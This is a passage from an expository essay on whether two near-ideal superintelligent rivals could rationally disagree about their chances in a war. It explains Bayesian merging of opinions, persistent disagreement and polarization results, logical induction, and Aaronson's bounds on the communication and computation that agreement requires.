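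If training data counts as experience, as Fey and Ramsay's view of education suggests, then two systems that rival companies trained on different data differ partly in their private information. They could not simply hand it over, since a trained network does not keep a list of what it has read and why it believes each thing. They could exchange estimates instead, which are all they need to share. But each system also has to know what the other would have announced if the facts had been different. In the example with nine states, B could rule out state 4 only because it knew how A would have reacted to it. A system with a copy of its rival's weights could find this out by running the copy on invented cases, but a system without one would have to guess.

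A network's design, starting point and training procedure are harder to treat as information about the world. If two networks received identical data and still gave different odds for a war, they would have no further information to exchange. Such differences should matter most where there is little relevant data, and no data describe a war between two superintelligences. A common prior describes two copies of one model well, because they begin with identical weights and differ only in what each has seen since.

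A very good reasoner might learn to distrust its own prior. If it found that another random starting point would have made it as sure of losing as it now is of winning, it would have a reason to move its estimate towards the middle, and a rival that did the same would end up closer to it. The standard definition of rationality does not require this, because Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, determines how to update a prior but not which prior to start with. Two superintelligences could both follow the rule perfectly, share everything they know, and still fight because each expected to win. The sixth step of the argument would then be right that misperception did not cause their war, but wrong about what did, because the cause would be their different priors rather than private information, a commitment problem or an indivisible stake.

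## Two observers of the same evidence: do their beliefs converge?

If two rivals with different priors see the same events for long enough, the evidence might outweigh what each believed at the start. A gap in their estimates that could have caused a war would then close by itself. Statisticians have often used this idea to defend personal priors in science. The strongest result in its favour is a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, who proved that, on one condition, learners with different priors come to agree about the entire future. Economists and philosophers call this the merging of opinions.

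### The merging theorem

Suppose A and B watch the same endless stream of observations, such as coin flips or missile tests. Each starts with a prior over the possible courses of the stream and updates it by Bayes' rule. The theorem requires B to give some probability, however small, to every event to which A gives any. Mathematicians then call A's prior absolutely continuous with respect to B's. B may still give odds of a billion to one against something that A thinks nearly certain.

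After n observations, the total variation distance between A and B is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event that the rest of the stream could settle. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if A is certain of something that B rules out. Blackwell and Dubins proved that if B considers possible everything that A does, A must give probability one to this distance shrinking to zero. If A also considers possible everything that B does, then B is equally sure of it. The agreement extends even to events that no finite number of observations can settle, such as whether heads will make up more than half of all flips in the long run.

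The proof tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that A's prior gave to the observations so far, divided by the probability that B's prior gave to them.

1. B always expects the ratio to stay level. For example, if A gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads and B gives it 50%, then heads multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. B considers these equally likely, and they average to 1.
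2. A quantity that cannot fall below zero, and that is always expected to stay level, cannot swing back and forth forever. The ratio therefore settles down to a limit.
3. Absolute continuity ensures that on the streams A expects, the limit is a finite number above zero.
4. If A and B still disagreed much about some future event, then learning whether it happened would move the ratio. Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, they must agree about almost everything. The distance between them is exactly the average further change in the ratio that B expects, divided by twice its present value.

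Without the condition, the ratio may not settle. Suppose A is certain that a coin lands heads 75% of the time, and B is certain that it lands heads 30% of the time. If A is right, the ratio grows without limit. But neither changes its mind, because each gives every other value zero probability. Their forecasts for the next flip will always differ by 45 percentage points.

### Six hundred flips of a coin

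The theorem doesn't specify how long agreement takes. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online economics course, illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. A sceptic starts with a Beta(1,8) prior, forecasts as if one head and eight tails had already come up, and so gives the first flip a 1/9 chance of heads. An optimist starts with Beta(8,1), as if after eight heads and one tail, and gives it an 8/9 chance. The total variation distance between their priors is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.

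The lecture then simulates 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, and 386 come up heads. The sceptic's forecast for the next flip is now 387/609, or about 63.5%, and the optimist's is 394/609, or about 64.7%. The forecasts differ by only about 0.01, but the distance between the two sets of beliefs is still 0.23.

The two figures are compatible because they concern different events. After watching the same 600 flips, the learners almost agree about the next one. But both have narrowed the coin's bias down to a range a few percentage points wide, so a one-point gap between their estimates matters when they predict the long-run share of heads. The optimist thinks there is about a 62% chance that this share will be above 64.1%, and the sceptic thinks there is about a 38% chance. Suppose the optimist would win a war if the share is above that threshold, and the sceptic would win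 otherwise. Each then thinks it has about a 62% chance of victory. Their estimates add up to about 1.23, so no deal can satisfy both, and they would fight, unless their combined losses from war would be at least 23% of the stake.

The distance falls slowly from there. With a coin of this bias, it averages roughly 5.85 divided by the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many flips, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000. Disagreements can last even longer when one learner's prior gives very little weight to the truth. In another of QuantEcon's simulations, where the coin's bias is drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, the distance still averages 0.30 after 2,000 flips. Beliefs converge most slowly for coins that land heads less than 0.4% of the time, to which the optimist's prior gave almost no weight.

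Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to the coin with a bias of 0.65. Each learner spreads its belief smoothly over all possible biases, so it gives zero probability to any exact bias, and therefore to the streams in which the long-run share of heads is exactly 65%. The theorem covers coins whose bias is drawn from a learner's own prior, as in the second simulation. With a fixed bias, the two learners still converge, because of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. After many flips, any smooth prior with some weight near the true bias leads to nearly the same bell curve, centred on the observed share of heads.

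The two learners can also agree with each other without matching an observer who knows the truth. An observer who knows that the bias is 0.65 is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.65, while both learners always give that exact value zero probability. Their forecasts of the next flip approach 0.65, but each learner's total variation distance from the informed observer stays at 1.

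Statisticians call a learner consistent if its beliefs concentrate around the true value as evidence accumulates. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that a Bayesian learner is consistent for every true value except a set of values to which its own prior gives zero probability. So a Bayesian is certain that it will learn the truth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. In 1986 Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the exceptions can matter when a problem has infinitely many unknowns. In their example the learner estimates the centre of a distribution of measurement errors without knowing the distribution's shape. Even if its prior gives some probability to answers arbitrarily close to the true one, its beliefs can settle on a wrong one. Forecasting a war is closer to this kind of problem than to estimating a coin's chance of landing heads, where only one number is unknown.

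### Agreeing about the tests but not about the war

Even when the theorem applies, it covers only events that the shared stream of evidence would eventually reveal. Rivals who watch each other's weapons tests care about who would win a war, and the tests are only indirect evidence of that. Two observers can therefore agree on every forecast of future tests and still reach opposite conclusions about who would win.

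In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out that nobody is completely sure what a piece of evidence means. An observation that supports a conclusion at first can stop supporting it when it keeps recurring. For example, inspectors who find nuclear residue at one site may suspect a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites would look like proof. But if they find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments or the local geology instead.

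Their model has two possible states of the world and a stream of signals of two kinds. To illustrate with weapons tests and made-up numbers, suppose A has a new weapon that is either sound, in which case A would win a war, or a dud, in which case B would. Both sides see every test, and each test is a hit or a miss. If both knew that a sound weapon hits 75% of the time and a dud 25%, they would eventually learn from the hit rate whether the weapon is sound.

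Suppose that each side is slightly unsure of these numbers. A is 99% confident that a sound weapon would hit between 75.5% and 76.5% of the time, and a dud between 23.5% and 24.5%. B is 99% confident that the ranges are 73.5% to 74.5% for a sound weapon and 25.5% to 26.5% for a dud. Each leaves a 1% chance that the tests measure nothing useful, so that any hit rate is equally likely whether or not the weapon is sound. At the start, A gives the weapon a 2/3 chance of being sound, and B gives it 1/3.

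After a very long series of tests, the hit rate settles at 76%, and both sides now forecast a 76% chance that the next test will be a hit. To A, this hit rate is about 9,900 times as likely if the weapon is sound as if it is a dud, so A becomes practically certain of victory. But 76% is outside both ranges that B expected, so B concludes that the tests are uninformative and goes back to its original 1/3 probability that the weapon is sound. B therefore gives itself a 2/3 chance of winning the war. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning now add up to 1.67, compared with 1.33 before the testing began.

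| Long-run hit rate | A's probability that the weapon is sound | B's probability that the weapon is sound | Sum of the two sides' chances of victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | nearly 1 | 1/3 | 1.67 |
| 74% | 2/3 | nearly 1 | 0.67 |
| 26% | 2/3 | nearly 0 | 1.67 |
| 24% | nearly 0 | 1/3 | 0.67 |

In all four cases one side learns the truth and the other learns nothing. This causes mutual optimism only in the two cases where the test results favour the side that learns the truth. In the other two, the sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than one, so a deal is easier to find than it was before the tests.

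Each side can foresee all this. A is 99% sure that it will learn whether the weapon is sound, and nearly as sure that B will not. B expects the reverse. Exchanging estimates would not help, just as in Alice and Bob's bet on the unfamiliar coin.

Expecting to disagree later can also delay a deal, as Acemoglu and colleagues show with a trading example. An asset will pay either 1 or nothing. Suppose the buyer thinks it has a 2/3 chance of paying and the owner thinks it has a 1/3 chance. If both knew what the coming signals meant, the buyer would buy immediately at a price of 1/3 and expect to gain 1/3. If they are slightly uncertain what the signals mean, the buyer prefers to wait. If the signals are good, the buyer expects to recognise this while the owner does not, and can still buy at 1/3. The expected gain from waiting is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A state that expects to understand the tests better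 than its rival may have a similar reason to postpone a settlement.

### How much does the shape of the doubt matter?

The weapons example depends on beliefs with implausibly sharp cutoffs. B, for instance, treats a hit rate of 74% as near-proof that the weapon is sound but 76% as meaningless. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in any model where learners are sure what the signals mean, adding an arbitrarily small amount of the right kind of doubt can make both learners almost certain that their beliefs will end up far apart. But the theorem does not show whether reasonable learners would have that kind of doubt.

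They therefore also consider smoother doubts, in which each learner expects a certain hit rate and gives less and less probability to rates further from it. The result depends on how fast the probability falls, or how thick the distribution's tails are. The probability falls extremely fast with exponential tails, as in the bell curve, and much more slowly with polynomial tails, for instance by a factor of four whenever the distance doubles.

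Suppose A expects a sound weapon to hit 90% of the time and a dud 10%, while B expects 60% and 40%. The observed hit rate is 90%, which is 30 points from what B expected of a sound weapon and 50 points from what it expected of a dud. If B's doubts about these rates are very small and have exponential tails, a 50-point gap is so much less likely than a 30-point gap that B becomes sure the weapon is sound, and agrees with A. If the doubts have polynomial tails, where doubling a gap makes it four times less likely, the odds that the weapon is sound rise by a factor of only (50/30)², or about 2.8. Starting from even odds, B gives the weapon a 74% chance of being sound, while A is nearly certain. Shrinking B's doubts further doesn't help, because it makes both gaps less likely in the same proportion.

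Under polynomial tails, however, the disagreement shrinks as the two expectations get closer. If A expects 76% and B expects 74%, as in the earlier example, B ends up about 99.8% sure that the weapon is sound. A lasting disagreement large enough that it could start a war therefore requires either sharp-edged beliefs or quite different ideas of what the tests measure.

Polynomial tails are the natural choice for a careful reasoner, because someone who doubts their own model of the tests is like someone using a bell curve of unknown width, which turns into a distribution with polynomial tails. So two systems with similar models will agree if they are confident in those models, but may go on disagreeing if they keep doubting them. Greater intelligence might make their models more similar, but it would not make it wise to stop doubting.

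Acemoglu and colleagues also find that beliefs can converge for a long time and then diverge. A short series of tests gives only coarse information, such as whether the hit rate is nearer to 75% or 25%. Learners with slightly different models agree on how to interpret that information, so each new test brings their beliefs closer. A long series reveals the exact hit rate, and their models differ on what the exact rate implies. If their doubts about the tests' accuracy are small enough, the period of convergence can be arbitrarily long. In the paper's example, the two learners start with beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3, and each is unsure of the tests' accuracy only in the third decimal place. Their expected disagreement falls at first, begins to grow quickly after about 30 tests, and eventually approaches 5/9, compared with 1/3 at the start.

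This complicates the proposal that two superintelligences could resolve a dispute about the odds with a small or simulated war. If they bind themselves to divide the resources according to the result, they do not need to agree about what it means. If they only hope that the result will persuade the loser, they need to agree on how well small wars predict large ones, and fighting more small wars may not bring them to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues note that letting learners choose which evidence to gather would not remove the problem, unless each possible result of the new evidence could occur in only one state of the world.

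### When the priors rule out different things

In those examples, each side considered every hit rate possible. Disagreement can be much more extreme when one side rules out something the other considers possible.

Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that a short run of shared evidence can easily drive two Bayesians apart. In a naval version of one of its examples, A's fleet suits either northern or southern waters. A is 90% sure that it suits the north, and B is 90% sure that it suits the south. The weather will force a battle in one place or the other with equal probability, and A will win if its fleet suits the place and lose otherwise. Both sides therefore give A a 50% chance of victory. Then they learn that the battle will be in the north. A's estimate of its own chance rises to 90%, and B's estimate of A's chance falls to 10%.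 A fact that neither side disputes has turned their agreement about A's chance into mutual optimism with an excess of 0.8, even though both followed Bayes' rule.

Nielsen and Stewart then show what happens in the long run without Blackwell and Dubins's condition. Any prior of A's divides into two parts, one covering streams that B's prior allows for and the other covering streams that B rules out. Let δ be the weight that A gives to the first part. As long as B considers possible every finite run of observations that A does, A must believe that the distance between their beliefs will shrink to 0 with probability δ and grow to 1 with probability 1 − δ. A must give zero probability to any other outcome, such as a lasting distance of 0.6. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law.

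In an exercise from QuantEcon's lecture, A thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is sure that it is at most 1/2 and thinks every value up to there equally likely. Then δ is 1/2, so A thinks there is an even chance that they will end up in total disagreement. But B is certain that they will agree, because A's prior covers everything that B considers possible. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, B will still attribute the excess heads to chance after a million flips.

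It is hard to decide whether B has a misperception. B's belief follows from its prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule, but most people would say that a million flips do not support that belief. The third step of the argument about superintelligences is that an ideally rational agent draws the conclusions its evidence supports. This step must therefore require agents to follow Bayes' rule and also exclude priors like B's.

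Nielsen and Stewart argue that absolute continuity cannot fill this gap, because rationality does not require it. The condition relates one prior to another, and nobody has explained which prior everyone else's should be compared with. A rule against giving anything zero probability would not help, since there are too many infinite streams for any prior to give each one a positive probability. The condition also does not measure how similar two opinions are. It can fail just because A gives an event one chance in a million and B gives it none, and it can hold when A gives an event 99% and B gives it 1%.

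Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, use bets to prove the theorem in a different way, which shows how much the condition assumes. Suppose A always gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads and B always gives it 50%. B pays A 9 for every head, and A pays B 11 for every tail. A expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1 per flip, and B expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1. If they repeat the bet forever, the law of large numbers makes each of them certain of winning an average of 1 per flip. They cannot both win, so A is certain of something that B considers impossible.

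Miller and Sanchirico prove that this works for any disagreement that keeps recurring and does not fade. Whenever their forecasts differ by more than some fixed amount, the two observers can place a suitable bet, and the sequence of bets turns a disagreement about how likely events are into a disagreement about which events are possible. Assuming absolute continuity therefore means assuming that no such sequence of bets exists, which is very close to assuming that their beliefs will converge.

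A prior can seem open-minded but be dogmatic about an infinite stream of evidence. A learner who gives the same probability to every sequence of heads and tails of a given finite length is certain that heads will make up half of the flips in the long run, and no sequence of flips will ever change its forecast for the next one.

Any prior over streams can be described as a tree with a branch for each possible next observation and a probability on every branch. Updating by Bayes' rule only moves a learner along the tree. If two people filled in their probabilities at random, there would be no reason for the numbers far out in one tree to resemble those in the other. Real learners come to agree because they share expectations that the future will resemble the past in various ways. Miller and Sanchirico accept this, and conclude that researchers should state such expectations openly and justify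 them instead of treating them as a technical condition.

The philosopher Zaffora Blando gives a condition for convergence that applies to machines in particular. *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* is about learners whose priors a computer program can calculate. For each prior, some streams of data are algorithmically random, which roughly means that they obey every statistical law that has probability 1 under the prior and that a program could in principle specify. If a learner believes that a coin is fair, for example, the random streams all have heads half the time in the long run. Zaffora Blando proves that if one learner's random streams are all random for the other as well, the learners' opinions merge. This holds for nearly all of the standard definitions of randomness. If the learners disagree about which streams are random, their opinions can polarise.

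This condition is easier to interpret than absolute continuity, because it describes what two learners expect the world to be like, but it is no easier to satisfy. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994 that opinions merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense only if absolute continuity holds, so any condition that guarantees merging also guarantees absolute continuity. Two AI systems trained similarly on similar data might well share enough expectations for their opinions to merge about physics or each other's hardware, but perhaps not about an unprecedented war.

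The theorem also assumes that learners observe each event with certainty, which intelligence reports seldom provide. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to evidence that is uncertain but "solid". With evidence he calls "fluid", opinions do not generally merge, and he concludes that rational learners can keep disagreeing in many such situations.

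### Learning how an opponent plays

A rival's behaviour is also evidence. Two powers that deal with each other for long enough might each learn to predict the other, and neither would then be surprised by a refusal to back down. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to show when this happens. In their model, players who repeat a game forever start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule, and always choose what is best given those beliefs. If each player considers possible everything that can actually happen under the players' real strategies, they all eventually predict the course of play correctly, and their behaviour comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

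Kalai and Lehrer defended this condition by pointing to a stronger one that is easier to picture, called the grain of truth. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability, however small, to the strategies the players actually use.

A grain of truth limits how often B can surprise A. Suppose B follows a fixed rule, and A gives that rule a prior probability of one in a thousand. Then the probability that A's prior gives to B's whole sequence of moves can never fall below one in a thousand. Each time A gives B's actual move a probability of 50% or less, that overall probability at least halves, and ten halvings would take it below one in a thousand. So B can surprise A in this way at most nine times, however long they play. Even a prior probability of one in a million allows only 19 such surprises.

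It is hard to ensure that each side's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some probability to the other's actual strategy. Suppose A thinks that B either always yields or always resists, and B thinks the same about A. The best strategy for each is to probe the other and adapt to the response. Both therefore adapt, which neither considered possible. If B resists on Monday and yields on Tuesday, A has observed something to which it gave zero probability, and it can no longer use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs. Each side can add adaptive opponents to the types it considers, but the best response to such an opponent may be to train it to yield later by accepting losses now, and that strategy isn't among those types either.

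The economist John Nachbar made this objection general. In Miller and Sanchirico's summary, if players agree to consider only a countable list of strategies, nothing guarantees that the best responses to beliefs about that list will be on it. By optimising, a player may therefore choose a strategy its opponent considers impossible. Miller and Sanchirico add that agreeing on a list would itself account for most of the convergence in beliefs. A game that goes on forever has uncountably many strategies, so players who start with the same countable list already know a great deal about each other.

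Some lists do contain their own best responses. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each player believes that the other chooses at random with even odds, then choosing at random is as good a response as any, and if both do so, both beliefs are true. But each belief is true only because the other player happens to hold a matching belief and respond to it by choosing at random. The players also have nothing to learn, because each one's list contains only that strategy.

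A superintelligence could consider far more strategies than a human general could, which makes its beliefs more likely to contain a grain of truth about any given opponent. But its own strategy would also be more complex, so its rival would have to consider more strategies too. If both become more intelligent at the same rate, neither necessarily gets better at predicting the other.

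## A war whose outcome could be computed: disagreement without missing information

In every disagreement so far, the rivals differed in something, such as their secrets, their priors or their view of what the evidence meant. Rivals who share all of these can still disagree, because working out what their shared knowledge implies may take more computation than either can perform.

Suppose A and B have the same model of a war between them. It contains 3,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bridge will hold or an ally will join, and a rule that gives the winner for every combination of answers. Both sides start out considering all combinations equally likely, then receive the same 10,000 intelligence reports. Each report establishes that at least one of three statements is true, for instance that the bridge will hold, the ally will stay out or the new radar will fail. A's chance of winning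 is the share of the combinations consistent with all the reports in which A wins. That share is an exact number that follows from what both sides know.

Neither side can calculate it, because there are 2^3000 combinations, a number with 904 digits. Picking them at random doesn't work either. A random combination agrees with any one report seven times out of eight, so if the reports concern unrelated facts, it agrees with all 10,000 about once in 10^580 tries. Both sides use shortcuts. A starts from a random combination and keeps changing answers until it fits every report. B fills in the answers one at a time and backs up when it gets stuck. Each finds thousands of combinations that fit, but each method reaches some kinds of combination more easily than others. A wins in 70% of the combinations that A finds, and B wins in 60% of those that B finds. Running either method for longer would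 reduce the random noise in its result but not this bias.

Suppose A calculates that fighting would win it 0.7 of the stake, while B calculates that A would win 0.4. If fighting costs each side 0.1, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no deal satisfies both. Now suppose the exact share is 0.55, and each side's method independently misses it by 0.15, with equal chances of being too high or too low. Then both sides are too optimistic a quarter of the time, as in this example. Both are too pessimistic another quarter of the time, and in the remaining half they agree on the same wrong number and can easily find a deal.

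### Why probability theory assumes perfect logic

Bayesian theory rules out this disagreement. The laws of probability require an agent to give every logical truth a probability of 1, and to give any consequence of a statement at least as much probability as the statement. An agent that is certain of the model and the reports must therefore be certain of the exact share they imply. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this idealization, in which an agent knows every consequence of what it knows.

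The usual defence of these laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are sure to lose. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a remote digit of π is 7, and so will buy or sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. If the digit is 7, the analyst loses 90 cents by selling the ticket, and if it is not, the analyst loses 10 cents by buying it. The digit could not have been different, so in either case the loss was certain from the start.

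But only a bookmaker who has computed the digit knows which ticket to offer. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the same example in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (2012, first published in 1967) to argue for a less demanding theory. The standard theory requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking instead requires consistency only across the possibilities that a person has not yet ruled out, including some that are logically impossible. On that view, A and B break no rule as long as neither has finished the calculation.

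Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, also relaxes the assumption, by letting agents be uncertain about whether one statement follows from another. The standard case is Einstein's discovery in 1915 that general relativity accounts for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the oddity for decades, but learning that the theory implied it still made the theory more credible. In the same way, A could learn something from its own computer as it would from a spy. But neither proposal does much to narrow down what probability A should hold before the computer finishes.

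### A market in unproved statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a more demanding standard in *Logical Induction*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety. They imagine a market in mathematical statements, where a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner's probability for a statement on a given day is the price at which anyone may buy shares from it or sell shares to it. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader who risks only a limited amount of money can make unlimited profits from its prices over time. Traders must use strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the computation they need grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

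Suppose a reasoner must price a new share every day that pays $1 if some remote digit of π is a 7, and it always sets the price at 30 cents. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader can sell it one share a day and make an average of 20 cents on each for as long as the market runs. A logical inductor cannot keep making this mistake. Its prices have to approach 10 cents, or follow the predictions if there is a fast way to predict the digits.

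The criterion guarantees that, in the limit, prices settle down and obey the laws of probability, so if one statement implies another, the implied statement's price ends up at least as high. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also points out that a logical inductor learns to recognise provable statements before the process that supplies it with proofs reaches them.

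The logical induction criterion does not guarantee useful estimates by any deadline. It rules out only unlimited profits, and no trader can win more than a finite amount in a finite time, so someone could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first thousand years with arbitrary numbers and it would still meet the criterion. A's 0.7 and B's 0.6 could therefore both come from logical inductors. Both would eventually arrive at 0.55, because a finite calculation settles the question, but A and B have to choose between war and peace long before that.

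Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs more than their present ones. Two of them would have a reason to keep calculating before deciding whether to fight, if neither lost much by waiting.

### Cheap messages and costly arithmetic

A and B might not need to finish the calculation if they could reach agreement by talking. Aumann proved that rational agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree, but his theorem does not establish how long the conversation would take or how hard it would be to work out what to say. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered both questions in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005).

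The conversation can be short. Suppose Alice and Bob want their estimates to end up within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Aaronson proves that on the order of 1/(δε²) messages of two bits each are enough, however much Alice and Bob know. The proof uses a third person, Charlie, who hears every message but has no evidence of his own.

1. When Alice announces her estimate, Charlie adopts it, since she knows everything he knows and more. When Bob replies, Charlie adopts Bob's.
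2. If Alice and Bob still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, Charlie's estimate therefore jumps by more than ε with at least that probability.
3. A Bayesian cannot predict the direction of their own next change of mind. It follows that each round of jumps raises the average square of Charlie's estimate by at least δε².
4. An estimate between 0 and 1 has a square of at most 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such rounds.

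In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. If they are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect that announcing her estimate will raise Bob's to 90% on average. In an ordinary argument, Bob might move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness.

Computing each message is much harder. When A announces 0.7, B has to work out what A could know that would lead to that number. After several rounds, that depends on what A thought B knew when B spoke earlier. Aaronson's agents handle this by sampling. B samples many situations that A might be in, then for each one samples many situations that B might be in from A's point of view, and so on, to a depth equal to the number of messages. The agents also add a little random noise to their announcements, because otherwise a tiny error in an estimate near a threshold could change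 the message. With enough samples, even an observer with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the conversation from one between ideal Bayesians.

In Aaronson's formula, the number of samples does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶).

| Agreement within | Allowed chance of failure | Messages, at most | Steps of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16 | a number with more than 11,000 digits |
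| 0.2 | 10% | 500 | a number with about 430 million digits |
| 0.1 | 5% | 4,000 | a number with about 240 billion digits |

A and B need the second row, because their combined cost of fighting is 0.2 and a deal exists whenever their estimates differ by no more than that. Two computers could send five hundred messages in less than a second, but no machine could do the computation. Aaronson expects better procedures to reduce the computation a great deal, and conjectures that the exponent could fall to the order of 1/(δε²). Here that is 250, and e^250 is still more than 10^108.

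Aaronson nevertheless concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, since neither the communication nor the computation required grows with the amount of knowledge, and he looked for the source of disagreement in the common prior instead. But his result assumes that the agents can evaluate the disputed quantity in any fully described situation and can draw random samples from the situations that fit what they know. A and B have the first ability, since the model's rule determines the winner for any combination, but they lack the second because their shortcuts do not draw fair samples. Aaronson justifies assuming both abilities by arguing that without them it is hard to see how the agents could form estimates before they started talking, and A and B face this difficulty.

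Aaronson also describes a result by the economist Robin Hanson about "Bayesian wannabes", agents with limited computing power who can reason about what they would believe if they had more. Under certain assumptions, two wannabes who knowingly disagree about some fact must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world. For A and B, this could be which shortcut is less biased for models like theirs, a mathematical question that no spy or weapons test could answer.

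An easier remedy is for each side to treat the other's result as evidence. If A thinks B's method is as accurate as its own, it should average the two estimates of its chance of winning, 0.7 and 0.4, and move to 0.55. If B does the same, they agree with almost no further computation. B might lie about its result, but A has the same model and can run B's method itself, which is easier than checking a claim about a secret weapon. However, if each side has some reason to think its own method better, they may weight the same two results differently and remain far enough apart to fight.

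### Agreement between people and AI systems

Researchers have since applied this theory to people working with AI systems, where a common prior is an even less natural assumption. Nayebi (2025) drops this assumption in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* and shows that, for one task and two agents, such as a person and a robot, on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages are enough, where D is the number of possible states of the task. The second term resembles Aaronson's. The first arises because the agents start from different priors and have to find one they can share. D is 2^3000 in the model of the war, so without a common prior even the conversation this result guarantees would be impossibly long. If the agents also have limited computing power and receive noisy messages, the resources they need grow exponentially in D. Nayebi also assumes that the agents want to cooperate, which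 rivals may not.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) reaches a more encouraging result without requiring the agents to be ideal Bayesians. A person and a model discuss a new prediction every day, and each forecast they make during a conversation must be unbiased, given what the other has just said. Over a long enough series of days, they agree within ε in at most 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days. For A and B's tolerances, that is 50 rounds. But the guarantee covers most days in a long series, and A and B have only one war to predict.

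Agreement also does not make an estimate accurate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists two questions that Aaronson's result leaves open: when agents can reach agreement with an efficient computation, and when the estimate they agree on is close to correct. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies a version where two agents tell each other which action they think is best until they agree. The value of the action they settle on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication to solve well. Inaccuracy matters to a state that wants good terms, but it matters less for peace, because two sides that both put one side's chance of winning at 0.7 can find a deal even if the true chance is 0.55.

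### Is this only bounded rationality?

In 2000 the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objected to Fearon's theory in *Security Studies*, arguing that experts with the same facts routinely disagree. Fearon had already classed such disagreements as bounded rationality. This reply is consistent, because his theory is about wars that perfect reasoners would still fight.

The reply is a bigger concession when the theory is applied to machines. Every physical agent has finite memory and time, so none is fully rational in the sense that excludes these disagreements. The third step of the argument about superintelligences allows for this by requiring only that a superintelligence be very nearly ideal. But a system can be close to ideal on most questions and far from it on one that requires a huge calculation. A machine that could search 10^30 times as many combinations as today's computers could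 handle only about 100 more yes-or-no facts by brute force, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. The model of the war has 3,000 such facts. Clever methods do far better than brute force on many problems of this kind, but A and B were already using them.

Whether A and B misperceive the war depends on what it means for evidence to support a belief. If evidence supports only what follows from it logically, their reports support 0.55 and both misperceive the war. Superintelligences would then misperceive whenever they had to act before finishing a relevant calculation, and the fifth step of the argument would be false. If evidence supports whatever a careful reasoner could conclude from it in the time available, neither side misperceives anything. The fifth step is then true, but the sixth is wrong about the cause of the war, since A and B know the same facts and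 have no trouble with promises or with dividing the stake.

A defender of the argument could count the output of each side's shortcut as private information. This works if exchanging the outputs ends the disagreement, but not if A and B have each seen both outputs and still weigh them differently. Kirshner's experts are often in that position, since they usually know each other's opinions.

### A hypothesis that was false all along

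Finding even one combination that fits all of A and B's reports is an instance of 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). If it is true, there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT with n yes-or-no facts. Many other results depend on it. For example, if ETH holds, no method for finding a group of k mutually connected points in a network can do much better than checking every group of k.

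Specialists had the same theorems and the same failed attempts to go on, but they differed in how confident they were. In a note from about 2024, published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch described the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) as widely believed. Ryan Williams published a list of personal probabilities in 2018 that gave ETH 70% and a stronger version of it 25%. 脊戸 reproduces the list in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a Japanese survey article. Gasarch's co-blogger Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions like the strong version, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future.

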